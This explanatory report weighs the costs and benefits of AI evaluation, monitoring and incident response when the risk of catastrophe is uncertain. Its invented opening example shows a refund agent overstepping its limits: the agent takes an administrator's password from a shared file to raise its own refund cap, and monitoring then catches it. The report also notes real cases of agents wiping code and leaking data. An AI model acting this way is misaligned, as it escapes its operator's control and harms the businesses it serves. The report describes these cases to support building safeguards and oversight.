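# Justifying AI evaluation and incident response when catastrophe is uncertain

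## What the infrastructure is and how spending on it can be justified

Companies and governments use AI evaluation to find out what a system can do, monitoring to watch how it behaves in use, and incident response to act when it fails. This work takes staff, computing power and time, and some of it delays products that would have done no harm. Its advocates often point to the risk of catastrophe, meaning a failure with losses on a national or global scale, up to human extinction. Informed people disagree widely about how likely that is, which has led to a dispute over whether the money would be well spent even if no catastrophe came, or whether only the worst case can justify it.

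### An invented example

Suppose a company builds an AI agent to handle refunds for online shops. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by taking actions in other software. Before release, staff send it a thousand made-up requests, some from pretend fraudsters, and count how often it pays out money it shouldn't. They also try to persuade it to exceed its limit of $200 a refund. This is an *evaluation*, a structured test of what an AI system can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards work.

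The agent passes and goes on sale. A second program then compares every refund with the agent's permissions. This is *monitoring*, the continuous observation of a system in training or use to detect failure or misuse. In the third week, an alarm goes off. The agent has found an administrator's password in a shared file and used it to raise its own limit. An engineer switches the agent off, cancels the password and saves the logs. Her colleagues trace the eleven shops whose accounts the agent changed and write to them the same evening. Before anyone restarts the agent, the team replays the episode to check that the repaired controls would have stopped it.

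Everything after the alarm is *incident response*, which means the people, powers, plans and tools that an organisation uses to detect, contain, investigate, report and recover from an incident. Most of these, including an off switch, had to be in place before the third week to be of any use.

The US government now has official names for such events. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from the federal standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA), lists ten voluntary practices. ("Super intelligence" in the title means AI. A recent executive order directs agencies to use the new term in official communications, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.) The agencies define a "control incident" as an occurrence in which an agent takes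 significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The password case fits this definition. If the monitor had caught the agent after it opened the file but before it used what it found there, the agencies would call it a near-miss, an occurrence that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident without becoming one.

Under their definition, NIST, NSA and CISA would not count a control incident if a fraudster had steered the agent to the password with instructions hidden in an email, because they treat an action that an attacker prompts as an instructed one. That definition is too narrow for weighing costs and benefits, since the shops lose the same money either way. For that purpose, an *incident* is better defined as any event in which an AI system causes harm or escapes its limits, and a *near-miss* as an event in which it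 almost does. Participants at a NIST workshop in May 2026 used a similarly broad scope. NIST's account, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions.

The company's conduct follows the agencies' later practices fairly closely. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* lists those practices in full, including pausing similar agents, preserving logs and rejected actions, and notifying every party whose systems the agent compromised, even one that was not its final target. Telling the shops differs from both incident reporting and information sharing, which slides from NIST's May workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), treat as separate. Incident reporting is a formal notification to a designated public authority. Information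 sharing is the continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, whether or not anything has gone wrong.

### Who does each job

Developers do most of the evaluation and incident response. They test their own models, hold the logs, and can shut the models off. Deployers, the companies that build someone else's model into a product, see what happens when customers use it and may be the first to notice trouble. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, also assigns roles to regulators, standards bodies, researchers and third-party evaluators. METR, a US nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, is a third-party evaluator.

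Governments have built their own institutes to test AI models. The UK has the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and the US has a centre at NIST. The US centre was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until autumn 2026, when it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before and after release. It has completed more than 40 evaluations, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that evaluators can see the model's underlying capabilities.

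It is hard to tell how steadily the US centre is now working. *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, an undated item on the news aggregator Head Topics, reports that the centre has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its regular assessments. But on 24 November the centre asked for comments on a draft guide, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is the extra ability a person gains from using a model.

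Methods for testing AI systems before release have matured faster than methods for monitoring them afterwards. The US centre held three workshops on monitoring in 2025, and in the resulting review NIST (2026) recorded repeated calls for guidance on basic methods such as field studies and incident monitoring. This gap matters, according to Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, because real users, real data and connected tools continue to shape a system's behaviour after release, so no earlier test can establish conclusively how it will behave. The institute's scheme for assessing incident response starts from the premise that ["incidents are inevitable"]. That premise is easier to accept after a summer and autumn in which four AI companies disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised agent actions, by the count of a security vendor's co-founder in TechRadar's *NIST published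 the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*. The division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users also remains unsettled, and NIST still listed it as future work after a workshop with more than 400 participants.

### Choosing without agreed odds

A cost-benefit analysis normally begins with the probabilities of different outcomes. Under *deep uncertainty*, the people involved cannot agree on those probabilities, or even on which outcomes are possible. AI catastrophe is an example. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) note in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that experts differ by orders of magnitude about when advanced AI will arrive. They distrust the usual government practice of ranking threats by likelihood and impact and preparing for those at the top of the list. They point out that pandemic influenza topped the UK's risk register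 from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not anticipate that people without symptoms would spread COVID-19.

Climate planners faced the same difficulty earlier, and much of the vocabulary comes from them. PIK's *Ways of framing adaptation* describes one way to handle it, which is to start from a concrete decision, such as how much to raise a dike, and only then gather what is known about the range of possible impacts. Policy documents in that tradition favour no-regret and low-regret options. A *no-regret measure* has benefits that at least cover its costs in every future considered. A *low-regret measure* loses a little in the worst of them. Both labels depend on which futures the planner considers, and leaving out those in which a measure does badly can make almost any measure look no-regret.

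People also use the term more loosely. IUCN (2022), the conservation union, describes the no-regrets approach as maximising the positive and minimising the negative aspects of adaptation, a weaker requirement than covering costs. Mengesha and colleagues call a government capability no-regret if it is useful in any future and never backfires. They score this by counting the scenarios in which the capability applies, helps at least moderately and does no severe harm to others. The score excludes the price of building the capability, so a capability could rank first and still cost more than it is worth.

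*Minimax regret* is a decision rule, distinct from other concepts with "regret" in their names. The decision-maker first identifies the best choice in hindsight for each possible future, then works out how far each option falls short of that choice in each future, and finally picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest.

A small calculation shows how far apart the two ideas are. Imagine a programme that costs $100 million, brings no everyday benefit, and would prevent $100 billion of losses if a catastrophe threatened. In a calm future, paying for it is a mistake worth $100 million. In a dangerous future, refusing to pay is a mistake worth $99.9 billion. Minimax regret therefore recommends the programme. But the programme is not a no-regret measure, since in the calm future the $100 million is simply gone. The rule also uses no probabilities at all: its verdict would be the same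 if the dangerous future had one chance in a billion of arriving. Someone who shows that a programme minimises the largest regret has not shown that it pays for itself in ordinary times, and the two claims need separate arguments. (The "minimax" rule in Mengesha and colleagues is a third thing, which tells governments to hold every capability that has no substitute.)

*Option value* is the value of being able to decide later, with better information, instead of committing now. The refund company could deploy its agent to all its customers at once, abandon the product, or run the agent with ten shops for three months and then choose. Option value is what the company gains from having the third choice. In climate policy, the IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) uses an older phrase for this pattern, "act, then learn, and then act again". If the company learns nothing new in the three months,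 it has only delayed its decision.

When nobody can estimate the benefit of spending, an analyst can use *break-even analysis* to work out how large the benefit would have to be to cover the cost. Readers then judge whether a benefit that large is plausible. The analysis also shows which disagreements matter to the decision, because two people whose estimates of a risk differ tenfold may both put the benefit on the same side of the break-even point.

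### The sum

All of this fits into one piece of accounting:

Net value = everyday benefits + option value + (probability of catastrophe × loss × share of that expected loss prevented) − cost

The principle comes from ordinary public cost-benefit analysis. *Circular A-4* (2023), guidance from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), defines monetised net benefits as benefits minus costs. OMB rescinded that edition in January 2025 and returned to the 2003 one, but the idea is much older than either. Each term covers the same period, usually a year. *Everyday benefits* are gains that arrive even if no catastrophe ever threatens, such as fewer wrongful refunds. Ziosi and colleagues list other benefits of risk management to an organisation, including easier compliance with regulation and better internal decisions. Probability times loss gives the expected loss, which is the average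 yearly damage over many imagined years. Cost should include delayed products and false alarms as well as salaries.

In a hypothetical example, a programme of evaluation, monitoring and incident response costs $100 million a year. The yearly chance of a catastrophe that would destroy $1 trillion is 0.1%, so the expected loss is $1 billion a year. If we leave out option value for now, a programme with no everyday benefits must prevent 10% of the expected loss to break even. If everyday benefits are worth $60 million a year, the programme needs to prevent only 4% of the expected loss to cover the remaining $40 million. If they are worth $100 million, it breaks even without preventing any of the expected loss.

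People in this dispute cannot agree on the 0.1% chance, so the table uses a range of values. For each one, it gives the share of the expected loss that the programme must prevent to break even.

| Everyday benefits a year | Yearly chance 1% | Yearly chance 0.1% | Yearly chance 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 10% | 100% |
| $60 million | 0.4% | 4% | 40% |
| $100 million | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On the top line, the result depends almost entirely on the probability of catastrophe. If that probability is below 0.01%, a programme without other benefits fails even if it prevents every catastrophe. On the bottom line, the probability no longer affects the result, which is why so much of the argument is about whether the everyday benefits are real. A 4% reduction, like the probability, cannot be looked up, because it is a claim about how often a test or an alarm would change the course of an event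 that has not happened.

The easiest mistake in adding up the benefits is to count one avoided loss twice, usually by including it again in option value. Suppose the programme costs $100 million, has no everyday benefits, and would prevent 5% of the expected loss, worth $50 million. If an advocate adds another $50 million of option value because early warning would let a government halt a dangerous release, the programme seems to break even. It is still $50 million short, because the purpose of halting the release is to avoid the catastrophe, and the first $50 million already covers that. Option value should include only benefits not counted elsewhere, such as the profit from a safe product that a company would otherwise have abandoned out of caution.

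Overlap between the parts of a programme causes a similar error. If evaluation and monitoring would each prevent 6% of the expected loss on their own, together they prevent 12% only if they never catch the same failure. If one would catch half of what the other catches, the total is 9%, and the programme in the example passes at 12% but fails at 9%. Small losses also need to be counted only once, so an ordinary fraud that the monitor stops belongs only under everyday benefits.

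Another error is to ignore *additionality*, the part of a benefit that would not have arisen without the spending. If developers would have run some of the tests anyway to please their customers, and those tests account for $20 million of the $60 million, only $40 million counts as the programme's benefit, and the share it must prevent rises from 4% to 6%. Analysts can avoid all these errors by describing the world with the programme and the world without it, listing each loss once in each, and subtracting one total from the other.

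Supporters and opponents of the spending mostly disagree about how much weight to give each cost and benefit. Some hold that everyday benefits cover all or most of the cost, so nobody has to settle the odds of disaster first. Others emphasise option value, arguing that companies and governments will know more in a few years and should pay to keep their choices open until then. A third group thinks the expected loss from a catastrophe is large enough to outweigh every other consideration, and that a programme designed around everyday gains may be the wrong one for the worst case. Sceptics of further spending argue that the cost is higher than it looks and the additional benefit smaller, so the cost can exceed the total benefit.

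## The case from benefits that arrive without a catastrophe

Some supporters of AI evaluation, monitoring and incident response argue that this work is worth funding even if no catastrophe ever occurs, just as a bank's fraud department is worth funding even if nobody ever robs the vault. They expect it to reduce ordinary failures, speed up repairs, help customers choose the right product, give people the confidence to use AI, and make a hasty political backlash less likely. A person who puts the chance of catastrophe at zero could accept all of these benefits. If the benefits together cover the cost of the work, any protection against a catastrophe comes at no extra cost.

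### Failures, repairs and purchases

The refund company can estimate how much money it would save by reducing failures. Suppose its agent handles 200,000 requests a month, the average refund is $50, and the agent pays out wrongly on 1% of requests. Those 2,000 mistakes cost $100,000 a month. If a test before release reveals that the agent accepts edited receipts, and fixing this halves the error rate, the company saves $50,000 a month for as long as it uses the agent.

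Some faults will get past the tests, and the loss then depends on how long they last. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the US research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) expects such faults to keep occurring. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents, which he called "normal accidents", are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and leave little time to correct an error. Companies are now putting AI agents into such systems, and the agents act faster than the people supervising them.

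Jackson's example of an expensive repair is a faulty update to ordinary software, which the security company CrowdStrike sent out in 2024. It crashed Windows computers so badly that they could not restart, and staff had to fix them by hand. He cites estimates that it cost US firms more than $5 billion and about $13 billion worldwide. The outage gives an idea of what one supplier's mistake can cost when recovery is slow, though evaluating AI models would not have prevented it.

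Good response tools also limit the damage that responders cause. If an AI system in a data centre starts disrupting other networks, an operator who cannot tell which customer's system is responsible may have to disconnect the whole building. Jackson recommends investing in the ability to find and stop just that system. Other customers would then keep working through the incident, which is a benefit even if AI poses no risk of human extinction.

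Evaluations also help buyers choose better products, a benefit that is easier to overlook because it doesn't depend on a failure occurring. A shop owner comparing two refund agents is unlikely to be able to test either one properly, but a published evaluation lets thousands of owners share the cost of a single test. If 5,000 shops each save $2,000 a year by picking the better agent, the evaluation is worth $10 million a year to them. Jackson suggests that private assessors or trusted government agencies could give buyers this kind of assurance, and that their assessments might help a country sell its AI products abroad.

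### What climate planners meant by "no regret"

Looking for benefits that do not depend on the feared outcome became popular in climate policy around 1990, when governments disagreed about how much warming to expect and what it would cost. Some ways of cutting emissions looked attractive regardless, because insulating a building reduces its owner's fuel bill and burning less coal gives a city cleaner air.

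The IPCC's second assessment, published in 1995, defined a no-regret measure as one whose benefits cover its cost even when the benefits of limiting climate change are left out. It reported agreement that countries could improve energy efficiency by perhaps 10–30% beyond existing trends over two to three decades at no net cost, or even at a profit. The definition was useful in a divided debate because a minister who thought the climate models were wrong could still approve a measure such as insulation.

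Planners later applied the term to adaptation, or preparing for a changed climate. Repairing leaking water mains is a typical example, since it saves water in any climate and matters more in a dry one. The accounting changed slightly, because adaptation planners can count damage from weather that already happens. A flood wall may therefore qualify because the river already floods.

Both versions apply to AI. Under the 1995 definition, an analyst would exclude the benefits of avoiding catastrophe and check whether the remaining benefits cover the cost. Under the adaptation version, those remaining benefits can include avoided losses from ordinary AI failures, since such failures already happen. Economists have long asked why anyone needs a programme to do things that pay for themselves, and sceptics of AI spending ask the same question. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group,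 answers that the slow progress of AI assurance is a market failure.

### The triple dividend of resilience

Disaster planners had a harder case to make than energy planners, because a flood wall doesn't lower fuel bills. Its cost is certain and immediate, while its benefit may come long after the minister who funded it has left office. In *The Triple Dividend of Resilience*, a report from the Overseas Development Institute and the World Bank, Tanner and colleagues (2015) tried to make the case for protection more attractive by counting more of its benefits.

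They first counted avoided losses, the lives and property that protection saves when a disaster strikes. Second, they counted the economic activity that lower risk makes possible. For example, a farmer behind a reliable embankment may buy a pump that she would not have risked buying on an unprotected flood plain. Third, they counted side benefits of the investment itself, such as a road along the top of the embankment or a cyclone shelter that serves as a school. Unlike avoided losses, the second and third kinds of benefit arrive even if no disaster happens.

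The best-known American figures are almost entirely about avoided losses. In *Natural Hazard Mitigation Saves* (2019), the National Institute of Building Sciences estimated that federal grants for reducing disaster damage save $6 for every $1 spent, and that modern building codes save $11. The savings come mainly from avoiding property damage, deaths, injuries and business closures. Engineers estimate how often floods, storms and earthquakes of each size will occur over the life of a building and average the results. A town could therefore spend money on flood protection, see no flood for fifty years, and get very little of it back.

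Those ratios are therefore poor support for the claim that safety spending pays off even if no disaster occurs. They also rest on long records of floods and storms, and AI has no such record. The comparison is more encouraging in that many of the disasters in the American study are fairly routine. A flood that happens every ten years is more like a wave of AI-assisted fraud than a civilisation-ending catastrophe, and protection against such fraud might be worth the money even to people who doubt extreme scenarios.

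The evidence for the other two dividends is thinner. Some of the best evidence is about the activity that lower risk makes possible. In a randomised experiment in northern Ghana, Karlan and colleagues (2014) gave some farmers rainfall insurance or the chance to buy it. Insured farmers invested more in their farms and made riskier production choices. This supports the mechanism that Tanner and colleagues describe, but insurance pays cash after a bad season and an embankment doesn't, so the size of the effect may not transfer. Side benefits are often obvious, as with the road on the embankment, but they differ between projects. Much of the evidence consists of case studies and estimates that planners made before construction, and neither gives a ratio that could be applied to AI.

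### Trust and backlash

Evaluation can bring benefits without a catastrophe if it gives hospitals and banks enough trust to buy AI systems they would otherwise avoid. The Federation of American Scientists cites polling that found only 32% of Americans trust AI, and it argues that unreliable systems reduce beneficial uses as well as threatening public safety. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) argues that companies scare away individual and institutional customers when they rush untrustworthy models to market without adequate review.

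The potential gain is large compared with the cost of a programme. If a country gains $200 billion a year from using AI, a $100 million programme would pay for itself by raising that gain by 0.05%. But no national statistic could detect a change that small, so advocates can always claim that the programme achieved it without anyone being able to check.

Some evidence also suggests that mistrust holds businesses back less than supporters of this argument suppose. Jackson reports a 2026 survey by the consultancy Deloitte of companies that already use AI. Only one in five had a mature model for governing autonomous agents, yet the companies were giving more workers access to AI and moving from pilot projects to full deployment. For most of them, weak oversight was evidently not a reason to wait. The survey is weak evidence about companies that stayed away, though, and those are the ones that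 better testing might persuade. A poll that finds low trust in AI doesn't show that better testing would increase trust, either. People may distrust AI because they fear for their jobs, and no evaluation of a model's reliability will change that.

The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, made a more political version of the argument in an August 2026 report on automated AI research, meaning the use of AI systems to develop better AI systems. It argued that if serious harms begin to appear, voters will demand action, and a government that has not prepared may adopt whatever policy is available. Its example is a recently proposed ban on AI data centres. Jackson adds that if a government seems to mishandle an incident, it could lose public trust and set back its country's AI efforts.

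Advocates often cite nuclear power as a precedent. In testimony to Congress, RAND's Jason Matheny warned that a major AI accident could cause the United States to lose its lead in the technology, much as nuclear accidents set back the acceptance of nuclear power. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 fits his warning, because it caused no detectable deaths but still did great damage to the industry's reputation. However, American utilities had started cancelling reactors several years earlier, as construction costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than they had expected. An analyst who blamed the accident for the industry's whole decline would therefore overstate the benefit of preventing it.

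The backlash argument relies on the kind of estimate that people turned to everyday benefits to avoid, a small change in probability multiplied by a large loss. Suppose a badly designed ban would cost $20 billion, and good incident response lowers the yearly chance of such a ban from 2% to 1.9%. The benefit is $20 million a year, a fifth of the programme's cost, but neither percentage comes from data. The value also depends on the politics of the person estimating it, since someone who thinks AI development is moving too fast might welcome the ban.

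### Resilience as a policy for AI

Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan have given the fullest defence of preparing for AI harms through ordinary policy. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to earlier general-purpose technologies, and they returned to its argument about safety in a May 2026 piece for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They define resilience as a system's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm.

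Much of Kapoor and Narayanan's case rests on the weakness of the main alternative, which is to keep dangerous AI capabilities out of the wrong hands. That approach has worked tolerably well for nuclear weapons because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent, since the basic techniques are widely known and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best. If restrictions delay the spread of dangerous capabilities by a few months at most, they argue, the urgent task is to strengthen society's defences before those capabilities spread.

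They take their evidence mainly from computer security. Self-spreading programs called worms once caused billions of dollars in damage. The remedies included better browsers and operating systems, faster repairs, automated testing, and rewards for people who reported flaws. None required governments to restrict access to computers. One testing tool, the fuzzer, feeds a program vast numbers of unexpected inputs to see what breaks it. Fuzzers have long outperformed people at finding flaws, and anyone can download one. Defenders gained more from them than attackers did, partly because defenders had better access to the systems they were testing.

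Their second example comes from biology. An attacker who gets dangerous advice from a chatbot still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders, and authorities can track access to dangerous materials. These defences help against biological threats whether or not AI is involved, so they fit the old definition of no regret about as closely as anything in the AI debate.

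Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that 15-year-olds could once bring down leading shopping sites, and that earlier government action might have reduced the harm. They also expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk from AI-assisted attacks. They are answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI differs from earlier technologies because its abilities emerge in ways that even its developers do not foresee. He thinks this justifies extraordinary government action. If he is right about unforeseen abilities, defenders may not know what to strengthen until they are attacked.

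Their argument also supports only part of the disputed spending. Kapoor and Narayanan think that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare, and they regard auditing and transparency as common ground with people who see AI as more dangerous. But most of the work they recommend takes place in hospitals, schools and laboratories and has little to do with evaluating AI models. A finance minister who accepted the whole essay could still spend all of a $100 million budget on repairing hospital software and none on evaluating models.

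### Jackson's four futures

Jackson argues that resilience can make a country or company richer as well as safer. He compares the race for advanced AI to a sprint followed by a marathon. The winner of the sprint gets the technology first, but the benefits then build up over years, and so do the costs of accidents, misuse and disruption. In the long run, the benefits minus those costs are what count.

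He describes four futures in which AI brings large benefits. In the mildest, incidents are occasional and local. In the next, they are frequent or large enough to cancel most of the benefit. In the third, damage spreads between companies and countries and slightly outweighs the benefit. In the worst, destructive incidents hit people repeatedly, and the harm comes close to catastrophe.

Jackson attaches no dollar values or probabilities to any of these. His only figure is in an illustration of the two middle futures, where a country or company that came second in the sprint suffers costs 5% lower than the winner's and eventually overtakes it as a result. The table shows why, with the yearly benefit of AI set at 100 in every future and costs chosen to match his descriptions. Its numbers are invented, apart from the 5%.

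| Future | Yearly cost of AI harms | Winner's net benefit | Net benefit with 5% lower costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant net benefit | 10 | 90 | 90.5 |
| Small net benefit | 96 | 4 | 8.8 |
| Small net cost | 104 | −4 | 1.2 |
| Significant net cost | 200 | −100 | −90 |

With a small net benefit, the 5% more than doubles what is left over each year. If the winner had a two-year head start, the runner-up would catch up less than four years after the winner started. With a significant net benefit, closing the gap with the same 5% would take 362 years. Resilience has such a large effect only when costs and benefits almost cancel out, and nobody knows whether they will. Jackson himself says that risk management matters less when the costs are small.

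Two features of the example make resilience look better than it may be. First, the example leaves out the cost of achieving the 5% saving. In the mildest future the saving is worth 0.5 a year, so any programme costing more than half a percent of AI's total benefit would lose money in that future. Second, the worst two futures involve major disruption to whole societies. If catastrophe includes losses on a national scale, much of that damage would count as catastrophic, so the argument from benefits without a catastrophe has to rely mostly on the two milder futures.

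Jackson also observes that many of the measures he recommends protect against more than one danger. This point holds up better, and it does not depend on there being a race. Stronger biosecurity would help with natural disease, just as many steps governments took after the attacks of 11 September 2001 proved useful in emergencies unrelated to terrorism. Most of his measures also work before anyone knows who caused an incident. For example, a limit on how many orders an agent can place in an hour will stop a confused agent and a hijacked one equally well.

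### The Institute for Progress's test

The Institute for Progress has turned the everyday argument into a test for choosing policies. In a July 2026 letter, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. In its response, the think tank found the risks plausible but hard to measure, and looked for policies that a government could adopt without waiting for agreement.

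It proposed five criteria. A measure should target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm, and it should slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible. It should impose low costs, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research and its risks prove unlikely. It should not systematically disadvantage cautious companies and countries, and it should not create a new regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse.

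The requirement about unlikely risks matters most here, and its wording is looser than it may seem, because a measure with no everyday benefit can satisfy it by being cheap. Climate policy definitions would class such a measure as low-regret rather than no-regret. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a guest post by Fist, Khan and colleagues presenting the same proposals, uses the more accurate label. Elsewhere the think tank sets a stricter standard, saying that its measures should "have upside" even if the risk proves unlikely.

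The feared risk, that AI will automate its own development, is also only one kind of AI catastrophe. Even if that never happens, criminals may still use AI to break into banks or design viruses. A measure can therefore pass the test because it protects against another extreme danger. A reader who doubts all such dangers would have to repeat the test assuming that none of them occurs.

One of the 23 proposals would cost about as much as the running example. The Institute for Progress wants Congress to give the US government's AI testing centre at least $84 million a year. It earlier proposed the same budget with a staff of 184, and the America First Policy Institute, another think tank, has suggested $50–100 million. The argument for acting immediately is that a stronger centre would help the government understand and reduce a variety of AI risks even without fully automated research. This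 is a reasonable expectation, but without an estimate of how much harm the centre would prevent, a sceptic has nothing to compare with the $84 million.

Other proposals vary widely in how clearly they pass this test. Better cybersecurity would be useful in almost any future. The think tank's proposed "fully verifiable data center" would help check compliance with agreements on AI development, but its everyday value is much harder to see if nobody ever needs such an agreement.

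### Breaking even on ordinary losses

Two RAND reports apply break-even reasoning to spending on AI safety. In *Valuing and Assessing Prevention and Preparedness for Potential Artificial Intelligence Disasters* (6 October 2025), Jackson and David Frelinger examine what must be true for the spending to make sense. RAND says the report offers a cost-benefit logic covering prevention, mitigation and response.

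The second report, *Reality Checking a Major National R&D Investment in AI Trustworthiness, Safety, and Security*, followed in March 2026. It uses break-even analysis to examine whether a major national research programme could be worthwhile under various plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs, according to *Feitscontrole van een groot nationaal onderzoeks- en ontwikkelingsinvestering in betrouwbaarheid* (2026), an entry on the public discussion site Society Speaks. Unlike a monitoring team or an off switch, research is worthwhile only if the researchers discover something useful and other people then adopt it.

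The same method applies to the $100 million programme. Suppose that ordinary AI failures, with no risk of catastrophe, cost a country $10 billion a year. The programme would recover its cost by preventing 1% of those losses. Preventing 0.6% would provide the $60 million of everyday benefits in the earlier example, leaving $40 million of the cost for other benefits to cover.

The table gives the share of ordinary losses that the programme must prevent to break even. The middle column adds $40 million a year of benefits from better purchasing and greater trust. The last column leaves out those benefits and assumes that developers' existing tests would have prevented half of the losses the programme prevents.

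| Ordinary losses a year | No other benefits | $40 million of other benefits | Half prevented anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 10% | 6% | 20% |
| $10 billion | 1% | 0.6% | 2% |
| $100 billion | 0.1% | 0.06% | 0.2% |

Preventing 1% of losses sounds easy. The case looks strong if ordinary losses are $10 billion, even after the deduction for tests that would have happened anyway, but doubtful if they are $1 billion. The argument therefore depends mostly on the size of ordinary losses, and the evidence on that is poor.

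Jackson lists many recently reported incidents, including agents wiping companies' code and leaking sensitive information, AI tools disrupting commercial services, and chatbots giving harmful advice. But he describes the costs so far as relatively modest, and says they have fallen largely on the people and organisations that caused them. Jackson and Frelinger estimate that plausible future incidents could cost from millions of dollars to billions or more. They based this range on analogies with cyber incidents, accidents and natural disasters, so it indicates what an AI incident might cost, not the typical annual cost of AI incidents.

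Counting news reports doesn't help much either. A deleted database may be a nuisance for a company with good backups but ruin one without any. Businesses also have reasons to keep quiet about failures, and many small losses, such as an hour spent correcting a chatbot's mistake, are never recorded as AI losses.

Losses would reach $10 billion a year if a million businesses each lost $10,000 annually. A single event on the scale of the CrowdStrike failure every year would exceed that total. If an AI system caused a $13 billion failure once every five years, losses would average $2.6 billion a year, and the programme would have to prevent nearly 4% of them. These are rough comparisons rather than measurements, but the losses are not absurd for a technology that companies are connecting to so much of their business.

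The programme can reduce losses only from failures it can detect or shorten. A monitor that watches agents' actions can stop a runaway refund, but it will not help a lawyer who copies an invented court case from a chatbot. If only a fifth of the $10 billion comes from failures the programme can detect or shorten, it must prevent 5% of those losses to save the same $100 million.

Everyday savings can also justify the programme as a whole without justifying every part of it. The $100 million programme might spend $70 million on monitoring and incident response, which save $120 million a year in ordinary losses, and $30 million on testing whether models could help someone build a biological weapon. The whole programme saves more than it costs. But unless the weapons tests also help with ordinary failures, dropping them would save $30 million without losing any of the everyday benefit, so they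 need a separate justification.

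## The case from keeping options open

Some supporters would fund AI evaluation and incident response even if the everyday benefits fell short of the cost. They argue that the largest decisions, such as whether to restrict a whole class of AI systems, could wait if someone pays now for the means to notice danger and act on it. In the 1970s, economists studying what to do with wild land worked out when such a payment is worthwhile.

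### Why it can pay to wait

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, analysed the choice between developing a piece of land and preserving it. Claude Henry, a French economist, published a similar result in the same year. The choice is lopsided because a government that preserves a valley can still flood it for a dam later, but can't get the valley back once it has built the dam.

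Suppose the dam would earn $10 million in its first decade and $50 million after that. The untouched valley would earn nothing in the first decade. After that, it would be worth $100 million if a plant that grows there proves medically useful, which has a 40% chance of happening, and nothing otherwise. The valley's average value in the later period is $40 million, less than the dam's, so an analyst who works with averages would build the dam now and expect $60 million in total. But by the end of the decade the government will know whether the plant is useful. If it waits, it can keep the valley if the plant is useful and build the dam if it isn't. Waiting is therefore worth an average of $40 million plus $30 million, or $70 million, which is more than building now even though the government gives up the dam's income for the first decade.

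Option value is the difference between choosing after the facts are in and choosing on averages alone:

Option value = average of the best later outcomes − best of the average later outcomes = 70 − 50 = $20 million

The value of being able to learn more before choosing can never be negative, because a government that learns something useless can still make the choice it would have made anyway. Economists often call this "quasi-option value", to distinguish it from an older concept that depends on people's dislike of risk.

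Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck arrived at the same idea through business investment. Their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty* treats the chance to build a factory like a stock option, a right to buy at a fixed price that the holder doesn't have to use. A factory might cost $10 million, which the firm can never recover, and earn $1 million this year. From next year it will earn either $1.5 million or $0.5 million a year for ever, with equal odds. At an interest rate of 10%, building today brings an average gain of $1 million, so the project passes the ordinary test. A firm that waits a year will build only if earnings rise. Waiting therefore gives it a 50% chance of gaining $6.5 million next year, which is worth about $3 million today.

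*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) showed that the two models are formally equivalent. In both, postponing a decision has value only because the decision-maker learns something in the meantime. The OECD likewise treats the opportunity to learn as necessary, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility.

Arrow and Fisher also assumed that information about the valley would arrive whether or not anyone developed it, which Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls "independent learning". This assumption fits AI badly, because a government that merely waits will learn little about what goes on inside AI companies, and some faults appear only when people use a system. Supporters of evaluation and monitoring are therefore asking governments to pay for learning that Arrow and Fisher assumed would be free.

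### Rules can be permanent too

Uncertainty doesn't always favour caution, even though an AI catastrophe might be permanent. In *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, Pindyck (1998) describes two kinds of irreversibility that ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out, one favouring delay and the other early action. A power company that installs scrubbers to clean its smoke can't get its money back if acid rain turns out to do little damage, which is a reason to wait before regulating. But greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for many years, and a damaged ecosystem may never recover, which is a reason to regulate early.

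In Pindyck's simplest model, a government can permanently end emissions of a pollutant, at a cost it will never recover. The damage from each unit of pollution drifts up and down at random. The government should act when the damage reaches the ordinary break-even level multiplied by γ/(γ − 1), where γ is a number above 1 that falls as the damage becomes less predictable. With a discount rate of 4%, no underlying trend and a volatility of 20% a year, γ is 2, so the government should wait until the damage is twice the break-even level. At a volatility of 40%, it should wait until the damage is almost four times that level.

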